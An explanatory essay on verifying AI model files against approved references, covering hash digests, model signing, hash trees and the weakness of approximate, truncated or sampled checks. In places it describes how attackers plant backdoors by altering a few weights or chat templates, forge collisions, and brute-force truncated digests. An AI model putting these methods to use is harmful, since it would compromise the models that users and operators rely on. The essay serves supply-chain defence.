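# Can approximate matching verify an AI model against a recorded reference?

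## What it means to check a model against a recorded reference

Before an organisation runs a machine-learning model, it can check that the files on its disk are the ones somebody approved. The standard method uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length called a digest. Whoever approves the model records its digest, which is computed again when the model is loaded. The model may load only if the two digests match exactly. This strictness can obstruct legitimate work with large models, which makes it attractive to use looser checks that accept files, weights or outputs close to the reference.

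Suppose a company's security team tests a language model in March, approves it, and records the SHA-256 digest of its weight file. In June, an engineer preparing to deploy the model finds that the file on the server has a different digest. She compares it byte by byte with the archived copy of the approved file and finds that 99.99 per cent of the bytes agree. The model still answers her test questions as it did before. She proposes to accept the file because it is almost the same as the approved one.

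Any of several events would have given her this same percentage. A failing disk may have damaged a few blocks. A colleague may have rebuilt the file from the same source on a different kind of processor. Or someone may have deliberately altered a handful of weights. In one experiment in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), changing six parameters was enough to plant a hidden trigger in a small image classifier.

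### The files, the digest and the signature

A model artefact is the set of files used to run a model. It includes the weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that training produced), a configuration file that gives the shape of the network, and a tokenizer that cuts text into the units the network reads. A chat model also needs a template that arranges the conversation into the layout the network expects. Some models come with program code, which is part of the artefact too.

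The parts of a model differ greatly in size. Hugging Face's *custom_generate_example*, a demonstration repository on a public hub for models, takes up 1.99 GB, including a 687-byte configuration file, a 2.51 kB chat template and a folder of code. Someone could replace the whole template without changing more than 99.999 per cent of the bytes. The GGUF format, common among people who run models on their own computers, stores the template in the same file as the weights, and according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), an ordinary file editor can change it. When Google announced the first stable version of an open-source model-signing library in April 2025, it described a similar range of tampering: slight changes to weights, hidden behaviours that only certain inputs trigger, and malicious code inside the saved file.

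The digest covers all of this evenly, in large files and small. The US standards institute NIST specifies SHA-256 in its *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), which bases the security of its hash functions on the computational infeasibility of finding a message that has a given digest, or two different messages with the same digest (a collision). Collisions must exist, since there are far more possible files than digests, but nobody knows how to find one for SHA-256. The digests also don't show how similar two files are. Flipping one bit in a file of several gigabytes produces a digest that looks unrelated to the old one, so the engineer had to go back to the archived copy to learn that her file was close.

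A digest is only as trustworthy as the place where the verifier finds it, because an attacker who can replace both the model and the recorded digest will pass the comparison every time. A digital signature lets the verifier detect unauthorised changes and confirm who signed, the two uses that NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) gives for signatures. The signer computes the signature from the digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it.

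Since a model has many files, the signer normally signs a manifest, which lists the files with a digest for each. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry format in which one signature covers the whole list, binding weights, configuration and tokenizer together. The recorded reference may be such a manifest, a bare digest in a safe place, or a stored copy of the model. It must date from the model's approval and have been protected from alteration since.

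A typical check involves three parties, which CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, calls the producer, the distributor, and the consumer. The producer makes and signs the model, the distributor, such as a model hub, stores it and passes it on, and the consumer runs it. A consumer that tests models before use, like the company in the example, may also record its own reference. The check protects the model from the time the reference is recorded until the model is loaded. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, assume an adversary who can tamper with files in transit, on the user's own storage, or by taking over the hub. The attacker can also be an insider, and they cite the case of an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance.

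### Two kinds of error and two kinds of threat

A check makes a false acceptance when it passes an artefact it should have refused, and a false rejection when it refuses one it should have passed. False rejections are common and usually have ordinary causes. IBM's *Signature verification* page advises users to make sure, before they verify a model, that the weight files have fully downloaded and that they have not added, removed or modified anything in the folder. An incomplete download or a changed folder would make an authentic model fail. Downloading the model again fixes the problem and takes an afternoon at most.

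How much a false acceptance matters depends on what caused the difference. Disk and network errors don't depend on how the data will be checked, so an error rate is a fair measure of protection against them. A 32-bit checksum misses random corruption about once in four billion times, which is rare enough for most purposes.

An adversary who knows the check can start with the altered model he wants the victim to run and search for a version that passes. If the check is CRC-32, a common 32-bit checksum, he can always restore the expected value by adjusting four bytes. The one-in-four-billion chance that a random change goes undetected therefore doesn't apply to him. Similarly, a detection rate that researchers measure on known attacks doesn't show how often the check will catch an attacker who reads their paper and tries a different method.

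A check is sound if an adversary who knows how it works cannot feasibly cause a false acceptance. Comparing full SHA-256 digests meets this standard as long as the reference is authentic, because a different file that passed would be a collision. Collisions exist, but the standard only requires that no one can feasibly compute one. A check that relies on luck or on the attacker not knowing the method is not sound.

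### Why people want a looser check

The engineer's proposal has some merit, because exact matching rejects many harmless changes, most often those made by conversion. Quantisation, for example, stores each weight in fewer bits, such as four instead of sixteen, so that a large model fits on a modest machine. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) explains how this works in GGUF files. The software divides the weights into small blocks, then stores a small whole number for each weight and a shared scale for each block. Multiplying the two gives roughly the original weight. Although this changes the model only slightly, it changes the digest completely, so the producer's signature on the original weights can't verify the quantised file, which is typically the one people run with local software.

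Honest builds also differ from each other. The quantising program searches for the scale that best fits each block, and some processors round once after a multiplication and an addition, while others round after each. When two scales fit almost equally well, this difference can change which one the program chooses, and therefore the bytes in the file. Liu and Tsai found such differences between two ordinary machines in three of the four formats they compared. A signature from whoever quantised the model is not enough either. It identifies the converter but doesn't show that the file came faithfully from the approved weights, so a dishonest converter can validly sign a backdoored file.

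A model may also be converted more than once. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, point out that models go through repeated fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) and quantisation, and that each step requires a new measurement and signature. A company with many variants of one model therefore has many references to maintain.

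Rounding also affects checks that compare results instead of files. Computers store most fractions only approximately, so the order of additions matters. For example, in standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. Running a large model involves billions of additions, and different hardware groups them differently. A verifier who repeated a computation and required identical output would sometimes reject honest work. Such rounding differences, in weights or in outputs, are benign drift.

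Hashing a large model also takes time. Spoczynski and Melara put the SHA-256 check of a 100 GB model on an ordinary processor at several minutes. Gan and Ghodsi report up to 26 seconds for a model of 1.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and they want the check to run before every use. Slow hashing is a weaker argument for approximation than it looks, because a check can do less work, or do it faster, and still require an exact match. Gan and Ghodsi moved the hashing onto the graphics processor and sped up model authentication by as much as 269 times while keeping the comparison exact.

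### What "approximate" can mean

People use the word for at least four practices, and an objection that sinks one of them may leave another afloat.

A verifier may compare only part of the material, but compare that part exactly. For example, they might check only the first eight characters of the digest, or hash the weights and skip the configuration. A partial check can still be strict if it covers everything the user loads. CoSAI notes that a hub may offer one model in several file formats, and that a user who needs only one format can verify only those files. The check is inadequate if the software also loads something it left out.

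Another practice replaces the ordinary digest with a similarity digest, or fuzzy hash, built so that similar files give similar digests. The standard vocabulary comes from *Approximate Matching* (Breitinger, White and colleagues, 2014), a NIST publication written largely for forensic investigators. An algorithm of this type extracts features from a file, such as the value and position of every sixteenth byte, and condenses them into a digest. A second function compares two digests and estimates how many features the files share. It returns a score between 0 and 1 instead of the yes or no of an ordinary hash comparison, and the user picks the threshold for a match.

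A verifier that has the approved weights, or a suitable digest of them, can measure how far a candidate model's weights differ from them. Write the approved weights as w₁, …, wₙ and the candidate's as w′₁, …, w′ₙ. The distance could be the largest single difference, max |wᵢ − w′ᵢ|, the average difference, or the number of weights that differ at all, and the candidate passes if the distance is below some threshold ε. Six large edits among a billion weights hardly change the average but produce a large maximum, while a tiny shift in every weight produces a small maximum but the highest possible count. Sharif has submitted a draft along these lines to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols. By Liu and Tsai's account, the draft would record an error tolerance for each layer of a quantised model alongside exact hashes.

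A verifier can compare the model's outputs instead of its files. The verifier repeats a recorded computation, or asks the running model a set of questions, and accepts the model if the results fall within a margin of those on record. When the weights are on another company's server, outputs may be all the verifier can examine. The comparison covers the model's behaviour only on the inputs the verifier tried.

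### What a passed check entitles the verifier to conclude

An exact match against an authentic reference shows only that these are the bytes the approver recorded. CoSAI states that a signature does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) ran 327 published model files, most of them quantised, and found seven in an official registry that did not function. It rebuilt five of the seven, and none turned out to be a corrupted file, so a digest comparison would not have stopped them. It also would not stop a backdoor that was already in the model on the day of approval.

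But within those limits, whatever the approver learned from testing the model also holds for the candidate. The two have the same contents, so nobody needs a theory of which changes preserve which properties.

An approximate match shows only that the candidate is within a given threshold of the reference on a given measure. Before loading the candidate, the verifier also needs to know that an adversary cannot make a distant model score as a close one, and that every model within the threshold deserves approval, including the worst one an adversary could build. Meeting one of these requirements does little to meet the other. For example, someone with both files on disk can measure the distance between them with no risk of forgery and still not know whether the difference is harmless.

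Breitinger and colleagues saw this problem in ordinary software. They thought approximate matching could help to block known bad files and similar ones, but considered it much less useful for deciding which files to allow, because malicious content often resembles benign content. In their example, a backdoored version of an ssh server, which handles remote logins, would approximately match the regular one. The engineer who found a 99.99 per cent match has the same problem. Her measurement is correct, but the remaining 0.01 per cent could still be a deliberate change.

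## How an exact hash check authorises loading

An exact check stops the engineer's file from loading because its digest is wrong, so she doesn't have to work out what the differing 0.01 per cent contains. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published the OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS) in June 2025. For a model made of many files, the format specifies how to record the reference and check a candidate against it.

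### Recording the reference

The signer first decides which files make up the model, and the check can't protect any file the signer leaves out. A folder downloaded from a hub often contains other files, such as a .git directory with the version history. In the worked example in Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), the user deletes that directory before signing. IBM tells users of its Granite models to have the verifying program skip it.

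A program then hashes each file and lists the results in a manifest, as pairs of a file path and a digest. The OMS library can use SHA-256 or BLAKE2, another cryptographic hash function, and it can hash a large file whole or in pieces. Listing each path with its own digest keeps the boundaries between files clear. If the program instead joined all the files end to end and hashed the result, a file containing "ab" followed by one containing "c" would give the same hash as "a" followed by "bc". The separate digests also make it possible to detect that someone has swapped the contents of two files.

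Two computers may list the same folder in different orders, producing manifests with the same entries but different digests. CoSAI therefore recommends converting the manifest to a fixed, or canonical, form before signing. The signer can also compute a single digest for the whole manifest, so that other documents can refer to the model by one value.

One signature then covers the manifest. Red Hat explains why older ways of signing software work poorly for models. If a producer signs the model as one package, a small change to a configuration file means signing and distributing the whole package again. If the producer signs each file separately, someone can combine files from different releases and every signature will still verify. An outdated chat template could then run with the current weights.

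Signing produces a small signature file that sits beside the model and leaves the model's own files unchanged. The signature file contains the manifest in the format of in-toto, a framework for recording the steps that produce a piece of software. An envelope around the manifest holds the signature, and an outer bundle adds what the verifier needs to check it, such as a public key or a chain of certificates.

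### Deciding whose signature to trust

Anyone can generate a key and sign a model with it, so a valid signature means little unless the verifier knows who should have signed. The simplest of the several ways OMS supports to establish this is a bare public key, which the signer shares with verifiers through a channel they trust. The private key can stay inside a hardware device, which makes it harder to steal.

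A certificate attaches a name to the public key. Many organisations already run a certificate authority that certifies the keys of their staff and machines, and OMS can use it. A signer can also certify its own key, but then the verifier has no outside confirmation of the name.

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, lets people sign models without keeping a long-lived key. The signer logs in through an existing account, such as a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links a key to that identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a transparency log, a public record that allows additions but no deletions. The signer receives proof of the entry, which lets people verify the model long after the certificate expires.

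The log is meant to expose misuse. If a rogue insider signs a model in the company's name, anyone can see the entry. But someone has to look, and *model-signing 1.1.1* (Sigstore, 2025), the documentation for the OMS library, tells signers to monitor the log for their own identity. The insider's model will pass verification until they notice an unexpected entry. Sigstore also needs a connection to its public servers. For clusters without internet access, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) uses keys or certificates instead.

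The library has no default setting for verification. The user has to supply a key or certificate or, with Sigstore, name both the expected identity and the service that confirmed it. For the Granite models, for example, IBM's instructions give an IBM email address and the address of IBM's login service.

As with a digest, it matters where the verifier gets this information. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* has users download the model, the signature and the certificate from NGC, the company's model catalogue. An attacker who took over the catalogue could replace all three, and the check would pass for new users but fail for anyone using a genuine certificate they had saved earlier. The verifying program also needs protection, and NVIDIA recommends comparing its downloaded package with an expected SHA-256 digest before installing it.

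### Loading or refusing

When someone wants to load the model, the program first checks the signature on the manifest, because an attacker could have written an unverified manifest. It then hashes the files on disk and compares the digests with the signed ones, all of which must match. In Red Hat's example, a user signs one of IBM's Granite models, verifies it, and deletes its configuration file. The next verification fails, although the weights are intact.

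The check is only protective if a failure stops the model from loading. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* notes that the signing tools leave this to the user, and introduces an add-on for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. The add-on runs a small verification step first, and the main program starts only if verification succeeds. The add-on is still early-stage software, and it skips any workload that doesn't carry a particular label when it is created.

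Kliukovkin has proposed building verification into KServe, a widely used platform for running models on Kubernetes. In his design the check "fails closed", so a missing signature or a crashed verifier blocks the model just as a wrong digest does. Otherwise an attacker who controls the storage could bypass the check by deleting the signature. Kliukovkin accepts that the same attacker can still keep the service from starting. He also allows a warning-only mode for organisations that are switching over, but he treats it as temporary and says it does not guarantee integrity.

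Personal computers have worked this way for more than a decade. Under Secure Boot, defined in the UEFI Forum's *Unified Extensible Firmware Interface Specification*, the firmware keeps one database of permitted certificates and digests and another of forbidden ones. It starts a boot program only if the program's digest or signer is in the permitted database and neither is in the forbidden one, so resembling a permitted program is not enough.

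Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA reports that since March 2025 it has signed every model it publishes in NGC, and calls itself the first major model hub to do so. IBM signs Granite models but labels the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes. The October 2025 version of the OMS library was still labelled "alpha", six months after the first stable release. Kliukovkin finds that producers have begun to sign models in earnest, but the people who run those models still have to check the signatures by hand.

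### What it would take to forge a match

The difficulty of getting a different file past the check depends on whether the attacker can choose both files. A hash function has second-preimage resistance if nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same digest as a given file. It has collision resistance if nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same digest.

Suppose the digest has n bits and the function has no weaknesses. Each file the attacker tries has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of matching a given digest, so finding a second preimage takes about 2ⁿ attempts. To find a collision, he can hash many files and compare all their digests with each other. With q files he has q(q − 1)/2 pairs, each with a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of matching, so he can expect a match once q reaches roughly 2^(n/2).

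For SHA-256, finding a collision takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or 3.4 × 10³⁸. A billion machines that each hashed a billion files a second would need around ten trillion years. Finding a second preimage takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, but fewer for very long files. *Second Preimages on n-bit Hash Functions for Much Less than 2ⁿ Work* (Kelsey and Schneier, 2005) describes an attack on functions that process a file block by block, as SHA-256 does. For an n-bit digest and a file of 2ᵏ blocks, the attack takes roughly 2^(n−k) attempts. A 100 GB weight file has about 2³¹ blocks, so the attack would take about 2²²⁵ attempts. These figures assume that the full digest is compared, and comparing only part of it reduces the number of attempts needed.

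Second-preimage resistance protects the reference when the producer is honest and the attacker arrives later, because the attacker must then match a digest he had no part in choosing. Collision resistance matters when the attacker helped to make the approved file. Without it, a contractor could prepare a harmless model and a backdoored one with the same digest, submit the harmless one for approval, and swap in the other afterwards. Weight files would suit this attack because a reviewer is unlikely to notice a few hundred odd bytes among billions of numbers.

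The older hash function MD5 shows why the difference matters in practice. *How to Break MD5 and Other Hash Functions* (Wang and Yu, 2005) describes a fast way to find collisions. *Short Chosen-Prefix Collisions for MD5 and the Creation of a Rogue CA Certificate* (Stevens, Sotirov and colleagues, 2009) describes an attack that used this weakness against a real certificate authority. The researchers prepared two certificates with the same MD5 digest, one for an ordinary website and one that would have let them issue certificates for any site on the web. The authority signed the ordinary certificate, and its signature was equally valid on the other.

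SHA-1 lasted longer than MD5, but Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017), in *The First Collision for Full SHA-1*, produced two different PDF files with the same digest. This took about 2⁶³ computations, whereas finding a collision in a 160-bit digest should take about 2⁸⁰. Nobody has shown a practical way to find a second preimage for MD5 or SHA-1, so an honestly made MD5 reference would still be very hard to match with a different file. But a verifier often can't know whether everyone who contributed to a file was honest, which is a good reason to use SHA-256.

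### Hash trees

SHA-256 works through a file in order, combining each 64-byte block with the result so far, so several processors can't share the work of hashing one file. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, lets them share it. The program cuts the file into blocks and hashes each one separately. It then hashes the resulting digests in pairs, and repeats this until a single digest, the root, remains. The root serves as the digest of the whole file.

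Changing one byte changes the digest of its block and every digest above it, up to the root. Two different files can have the same root only if two different inputs somewhere in the tree produce the same digest. Forging a match therefore requires a collision in the underlying hash function, provided the design distinguishes data blocks from pairs of digests.

The tree also lets a verifier check one part of a file without hashing the rest. A 100 GB file cut into blocks of 8,192 bytes has about 12 million blocks and a tree 24 levels high. To check a single block against the root, the verifier needs the block and one neighbouring digest from each level, a total of 768 bytes of digests. A producer who fine-tunes one layer of a model needs to rehash only that layer and the digests above it. The signer and verifier must agree on how to build the tree, because its root will not equal the ordinary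 SHA-256 digest of the same file.

Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, offers both hash trees and lattice hashing, which treats each block's digest as a list of numbers and adds the lists together. When a block changes, the program subtracts the old block's numbers from the sum and adds the new ones. Similar files still don't get similar digests, and the verifier still requires an exact match. The sum must be long to be secure. *Securing Update Propagation with Homomorphic Hashing* (Lewi et al., 2019) uses 1,024 numbers of 16 bits each, while Sentry uses only 32 numbers. A shorter sum makes collisions easier to find, so Sentry's hash tree looks like the safer choice.

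### The gap between checking and using a file

Suppose a program hashes a weight file at 10:00, finds a match, and opens the file again at 10:01 to load it. Anyone who can write to the disk in that minute can replace the file, and the program will load something it never checked. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

Spoczynski and Melara designed their system partly to close the gap between hashing a model file and loading it, but a code sample in their paper leaves it open. The sample reads the file to hash it, then passes its path to a loading function, which reads the file from disk again. It also marks the model as verified once it has computed a digest, even though it hasn't compared the digest with anything, and it checks signatures only if the caller supplies keys.

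The most direct remedy is to read the file into memory once, hash that copy, and load the model from the same copy. If the file is too large for this, the operating system can check the data as it is used. Linux's dm-verity feature holds the root of a hash tree and checks each block whenever it reads that block from the disk.

Kliukovkin's design reduces the risk that the model's files change after the check, but doesn't eliminate it. The program that serves the model has read-only access to the folder containing it, but another program that shares the folder might be able to change the files. The check also doesn't run again if only the main program restarts. He therefore has to assume that everything sharing the folder is trustworthy.

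An attacker could also tamper with the weights later, as they move from main memory to the graphics processor. Sentry and the system by Spoczynski and Melara both guard against this by hashing the weights on the graphics processor. By then, however, the software has already opened and interpreted the file. Some formats, including Python's pickle, can contain code that runs when the file is interpreted, so the malicious code that Google warned of could do its damage before the check began. Sentry also hashes only the weights, so the tokenizer and chat template need a separate check. A verifier who hashes on the graphics processor should still check the files before opening them, or refuse formats that can carry code. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule an organisation might set.

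### Is exact checking too slow?

How long a check takes depends on whether hashing or storage is slower. Gan and Ghodsi studied a case where hashing is slower because the weights are already in the graphics processor's memory. Sentry runs thousands of small tasks at once on the processor, each hashing one 8,192-byte block. Further rounds combine the digests into a tree.

The tests compared an NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card with a 64-core AMD Threadripper processor on five models with between 60 million and 1.6 billion parameters. The 269-fold speed-up came from the largest model with SHA-3, a newer hash function. With SHA-256 on the same card, Sentry was between 1.1 and 30 times as fast as the Threadripper, which has special instructions for that function. On an A100, a data-centre card, the gain with SHA-256 reached 52 times. The Threadripper hashed each model sequentially, so some of the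 speed-up probably comes from Sentry's use of a tree, which would also let the Threadripper's 64 cores share the work.

One version of Sentry copied all the layers into a single block of memory before hashing them, which took an extra 8.6 GB for the largest model. Another hashed the layers in place and needed only 54 MB.

Spoczynski and Melara propose a similar system for Intel graphics processors. It hashes a model piece by piece if the card can't hold it all. They plan to connect it to Intel's trusted hardware, which could attest that the check ran correctly. Most of their figures are estimates. They expect the time to check a 100 GB model to fall from minutes to seconds. They also estimate that an ordinary processor would need 50 to 100 hours to check 10,000 models of 50 GB each. That is 1.4 to 2.8 GB a second, fast enough to check a 100 GB model in roughly a minute, so the delay for a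 single model may be shorter than they suggest. Moving 100 GB to the graphics card would also take about three seconds at their figure of 32 GB a second, however fast the hashing is.

Kliukovkin measured a case in which storage is slower. His server, rented from Amazon, had eight virtual processors, 32 GB of memory, and a disk limited to about 131 MB a second. He downloaded files the size of models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, and timed the download with and without SHA-256. These are his median times in seconds:

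| File size | Download only | Hashing during download | Hashing after download |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 | 190.4 | 203.6 |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 | 2,219.8 | 3,406.8 |

Hashing during the download added almost no time, because the processor could hash the data faster than it arrived. Hashing the larger file afterwards added 53 per cent, or nearly 20 minutes. The file was too big to stay in memory, so the server read it all from the disk again, at about 118 MB a second. That is close to the disk's limit, so the processor spent most of that time waiting for data.

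If the disk were much faster, delivering several gigabytes a second, a single processor core would struggle to hash the data as quickly as it arrived. A hash tree or hashing several files in parallel would then work better. Kliukovkin did not measure how long the signature check takes, but that time doesn't depend on the size of the model.

The objection is stronger for a model already on the machine. Kliukovkin's server could start from a stored 140 GB copy in 11.7 seconds, while hashing that copy again first would have taken about 20 minutes. But his test files contained a tiny working model and a lot of random padding, which the server didn't need to load. A server for a real 70-billion-parameter model has to read all the weights before it can answer anything, and it can hash them as it reads.

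A verifier using approximate matching to measure how similar two whole models are would have to read as many bytes of the candidate as one checking whether they are identical.

### Where a match can still mislead

A signature identifies who made a statement but doesn't show that the statement is true. CoSAI has producers sign claims such as that a model has a certain digest, that a particular process created it, or that it achieved a certain score on a test. A signed record of a conversion is the same kind of claim. If a claim turns out to be a lie, the consumer can stop trusting the signer, but may already have been running the model for months.

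An honest signer can also unknowingly sign a model that an insider altered after training. The signature will then cover the altered files, and every later check will pass. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again on publication. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, want producers to sign during training. Sharif notes that even then, a signature on the finished files doesn't cover where the training data came from.

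Kliukovkin warns that old signatures are also a risk, because a verifier that checks only the signer will accept any model the trusted party has ever signed. An attacker who controls the storage could supply an earlier version with a known flaw, or a different model by the same producer. Kliukovkin proposes that the verifier also check the model's name and, where possible, its version.

Secure Boot had the same problem in 2020, when the security company Eclypsium reported BootHole, a flaw in a boot program called GRUB2 that is common on Linux machines. The flaw let attackers bypass Secure Boot. The flawed copies of GRUB2 had valid signatures and matched what their makers had released, so the only way to stop computers from accepting them was to add them to the list of forbidden programs.

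## Checks that cover only part of the digest or the files

A verifier can save effort by requiring an exact match on only part of the digest or the files. She might read only the first few characters of a digest, check a random sample of the weights, or hash the weights and ignore the smaller files. An attacker who knows what she skips can confine his changes to those parts.

### Why a nearly equal digest means nothing

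Designers of cryptographic hash functions aim for an avalanche effect, in which changing any one bit of the input flips each bit of the digest with a probability of about one half. For example, the stored bytes of "hello" and "Hello" differ in one bit, but their SHA-256 digests, which begin 2cf24dba and 185f8db3, differ in 125 of 256 bits.

Two unrelated files would give much the same result. Each pair of corresponding bits in their digests has an even chance of agreeing, so an average of 128 bits differ, and the number falls between 104 and 152 more than 99 per cent of the time. The engineer's file shares 99.99 per cent of its bytes with the approved one, but its digest is about as far from the recorded one as an unrelated file's would be.

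If her verifying program tolerated up to six wrong bits in the digest, an honest rebuild of the model would still fail, because its digest would differ from the recorded one in about 128 bits. Raising the tolerance to 128 bits would let the rebuild pass about half the time, but any other file would pass just as often. The six-bit tolerance would also make the attacker's search about 378 billion times shorter, because that many digests lie within six bits of the recorded one. This would do little harm, since he would still need more than 2²¹⁷ attempts, but the tolerance would have no benefit.

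If two SHA-256 digests agree in nearly every position, someone has probably copied one of them incorrectly or searched for a file whose digest nearly matches the other. Only a digest designed to reflect similarity can show that two files are similar.

### Matching the first eight characters

People usually write a SHA-256 digest as 64 hexadecimal characters of four bits each. The first eight characters therefore cover 32 bits, and an altered file has a 1 in 4,294,967,296 chance of matching them. An attacker can expect to find a match after about 4.3 billion attempts.

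SHA-256 processes a file in order, so an attacker can hash everything except the end once, then vary only the last few weights. If each weight takes 16 bits, changing the lowest two bits of the last 32 weights gives him 2⁶⁴ versions to try, with almost no effect on how the model behaves. At ten million attempts a second, one processor core would match the checked part of the digest in about seven minutes.

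The work grows quickly with each extra character:

| Characters compared | Bits | Attempts to match a given digest | Attempts to make two files that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 4.3 billion | 66 thousand |
| 16 | 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 4.3 billion |
| 32 | 128 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 64 | 256 | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

The last column shows how much work it takes to find a collision, which matters when the attacker helped to make the approved file. With eight characters, finding one takes less than a second.

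The protection a truncated digest gives depends on how much of it is kept. Half a SHA-256 digest is long enough to stop an attacker who has to match an honestly made file, but a well-funded attacker who can choose both files might find a collision. Eight characters are enough to tell a company's own models apart in a list, where nobody is trying to create a match, but too few to authorise loading a model.

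### Comparing digests by eye

Displaying the whole digest doesn't help if the reader skims it. Most research on this concerns secure messaging and remote login, where users compare fingerprints (short digests of encryption keys) to detect an eavesdropper.

Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations*, tested 1,047 people online. Participants saw a business card next to a phone, each displaying a fingerprint, and judged whether the two matched. The fingerprints were 112 bits long, or 28 hexadecimal characters. In the simulated attacks, 80 of the 112 bits agreed, including the first 24 and the last 24, where people tend to look. Each participant judged 40 pairs that counted towards the results, and four of these were attacks. The researchers tried six ways of writing the same information:

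| Format | Attacks missed | Share missed | Mean time per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal | 50 of 479 | 10.4% | 11.2 s |
| Words from the PGP list | 39 of 444 | 8.8% | 13.0 s |
| Base32 (letters and digits) | 38 of 447 | 8.5% | 10.2 s |
| Digits only | 59 of 931 | 6.3% | 10.6 s |
| Words from the Peerio list | 28 of 487 | 5.7% | 8.7 s |
| Generated sentences | 28 of 936 | 3.0% | 12.3 s |

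Hexadecimal, the usual format for file digests, did worst, though its results were statistically significantly worse only than those for digits and sentences, not Base32. Its exact miss rate is uncertain. In a second experiment with 400 new participants, people missed 16 of 236 attacks (6.8 per cent) on the same hexadecimal format. Grouping the characters differently changed how fast people worked but had no significant effect on how many attacks they missed.

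Real users may well do worse than the participants, who knew they were looking for eavesdroppers and were shown an attack in one pair out of ten. In a pilot study, people who saw attacks more often became better at spotting them, and someone who checks model digests at work might go years without seeing a mismatch. The researchers also excluded anyone who failed an attention test.

Dechand and colleagues calculated that an attacker would have about a 66 per cent chance of finding a suitable near match in 2⁴⁹ attempts. They assumed a deliberately slow hash function, but a good graphics card can compute ten billion plain SHA-256 digests a second. If the fingerprint were the first 112 bits of a SHA-256 digest, the same search would take one card about 16 hours.

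A full SHA-256 digest is more than twice as long as those fingerprints, so a convincing near match is harder to find, but the reader also has more to compare. In *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability*, Turner, Shahandashti and Petrie (2023) gave 162 people fingerprints of 20, 40 or 60 digits in the style of the messaging apps Signal and WhatsApp. The near matches differed in one group of five digits, just past the middle. People accepted significantly more of these as the fingerprints got longer, but rarely rejected identical pairs at any length. Finding such a near match for a 60-digit fingerprint would take about 2⁸³ hashes, or about 2⁹⁵ with the repeated hashing the apps use. That is more than any attacker could compute, so the experiment shows only the limits of human attention.

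Meylan and colleagues (2020) tracked the eye movements of 40 people as they checked downloaded files, and found the manual process cumbersome and error-prone. In a four-month trial with 134 people, a browser extension that compared the digests automatically significantly reduced errors. Anyone who hashes a model already has a computer that can compare all 64 characters of the digest as easily as eight, so they don't need to compare them by eye.

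### Checking a random sample

Comparing two digests takes almost no time, but computing one means reading the whole model. A verifier could try to avoid this by checking only part of the model. If the approver recorded the root of a hash tree, the verifier can pick blocks at random and check each one exactly.

Suppose the model has N blocks, an attacker has altered m of them, and the verifier checks k. Write C(N, k) for the number of ways to choose k blocks from N. Of these possible samples, C(N − m, k) contain only unaltered blocks. Every sample is equally likely, so she catches the attacker with probability

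P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k).

If a verifier checks three of ten blocks at random and two of the ten have been altered, 56 of the 120 possible samples contain neither altered block. Her chance of detecting the alteration is therefore 64/120, or 53 per cent.

For a large model, an approximation makes the required sample size easier to see. The first block she draws is unaltered with probability 1 − m/N. Each time she draws an unaltered block, altered ones make up a slightly larger share of what remains. Her chance of missing them all is therefore at most (1 − m/N)ᵏ, and so at most e^(−km/N). This last bound falls to 5 per cent when km/N reaches ln 20, or about 3, so checking 3N/m blocks is enough.

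She can't check far fewer blocks than this. The sample contains km/N altered blocks on average, and the chance that it contains at least one can't exceed that average. A 95 per cent chance of detection therefore requires at least 0.95N/m checks. Both bounds are proportional to N/m, so an attacker who alters half as many blocks forces her to check about twice as many.

Liu and Tsai apply this to a model with 7 billion weights, quantised in blocks of 256, which gives about 27 million blocks. If an attacker alters 100 of them, 810,000 checks, covering 3 per cent of the model, are enough for 95 per cent detection, and at least 260,000 are necessary.

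The saving is smaller than this suggests. Each block needs about 25 neighbouring digests, or 800 bytes, to connect it to the root. In a common four-bit format the block takes 144 bytes, so a verifier working over a network would fetch about 650 MB of digests to check 117 MB of weights. Liu and Tsai point out that sending the digests together, without repeating shared ones, would make that download a few times smaller. A verifier with the file on her own disk would also save less, because disks commonly deliver data in pages of 4,096 bytes, each holding about 28 blocks. Checking a random 3 per cent of the blocks would mean reading more than half of the pages.

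Liu and Tsai considered whether a verifier could confirm by sampling that someone had quantised a model honestly. To do so, she also needs the original weights for each block she checks. If the producer signed only an ordinary digest of the original file, she has to download all 14 GB to authenticate even one block.

The attacker can also make fewer changes. A hundred blocks hold 25,600 weights, but changing six parameters was enough to plant a backdoor in the small image classifier described earlier. If six were also enough in this model, the verifier would need to check 39 per cent of it to have a 95 per cent chance of catching the attacker when the changes were in six different blocks, and 95 per cent of it when they were all in one block.

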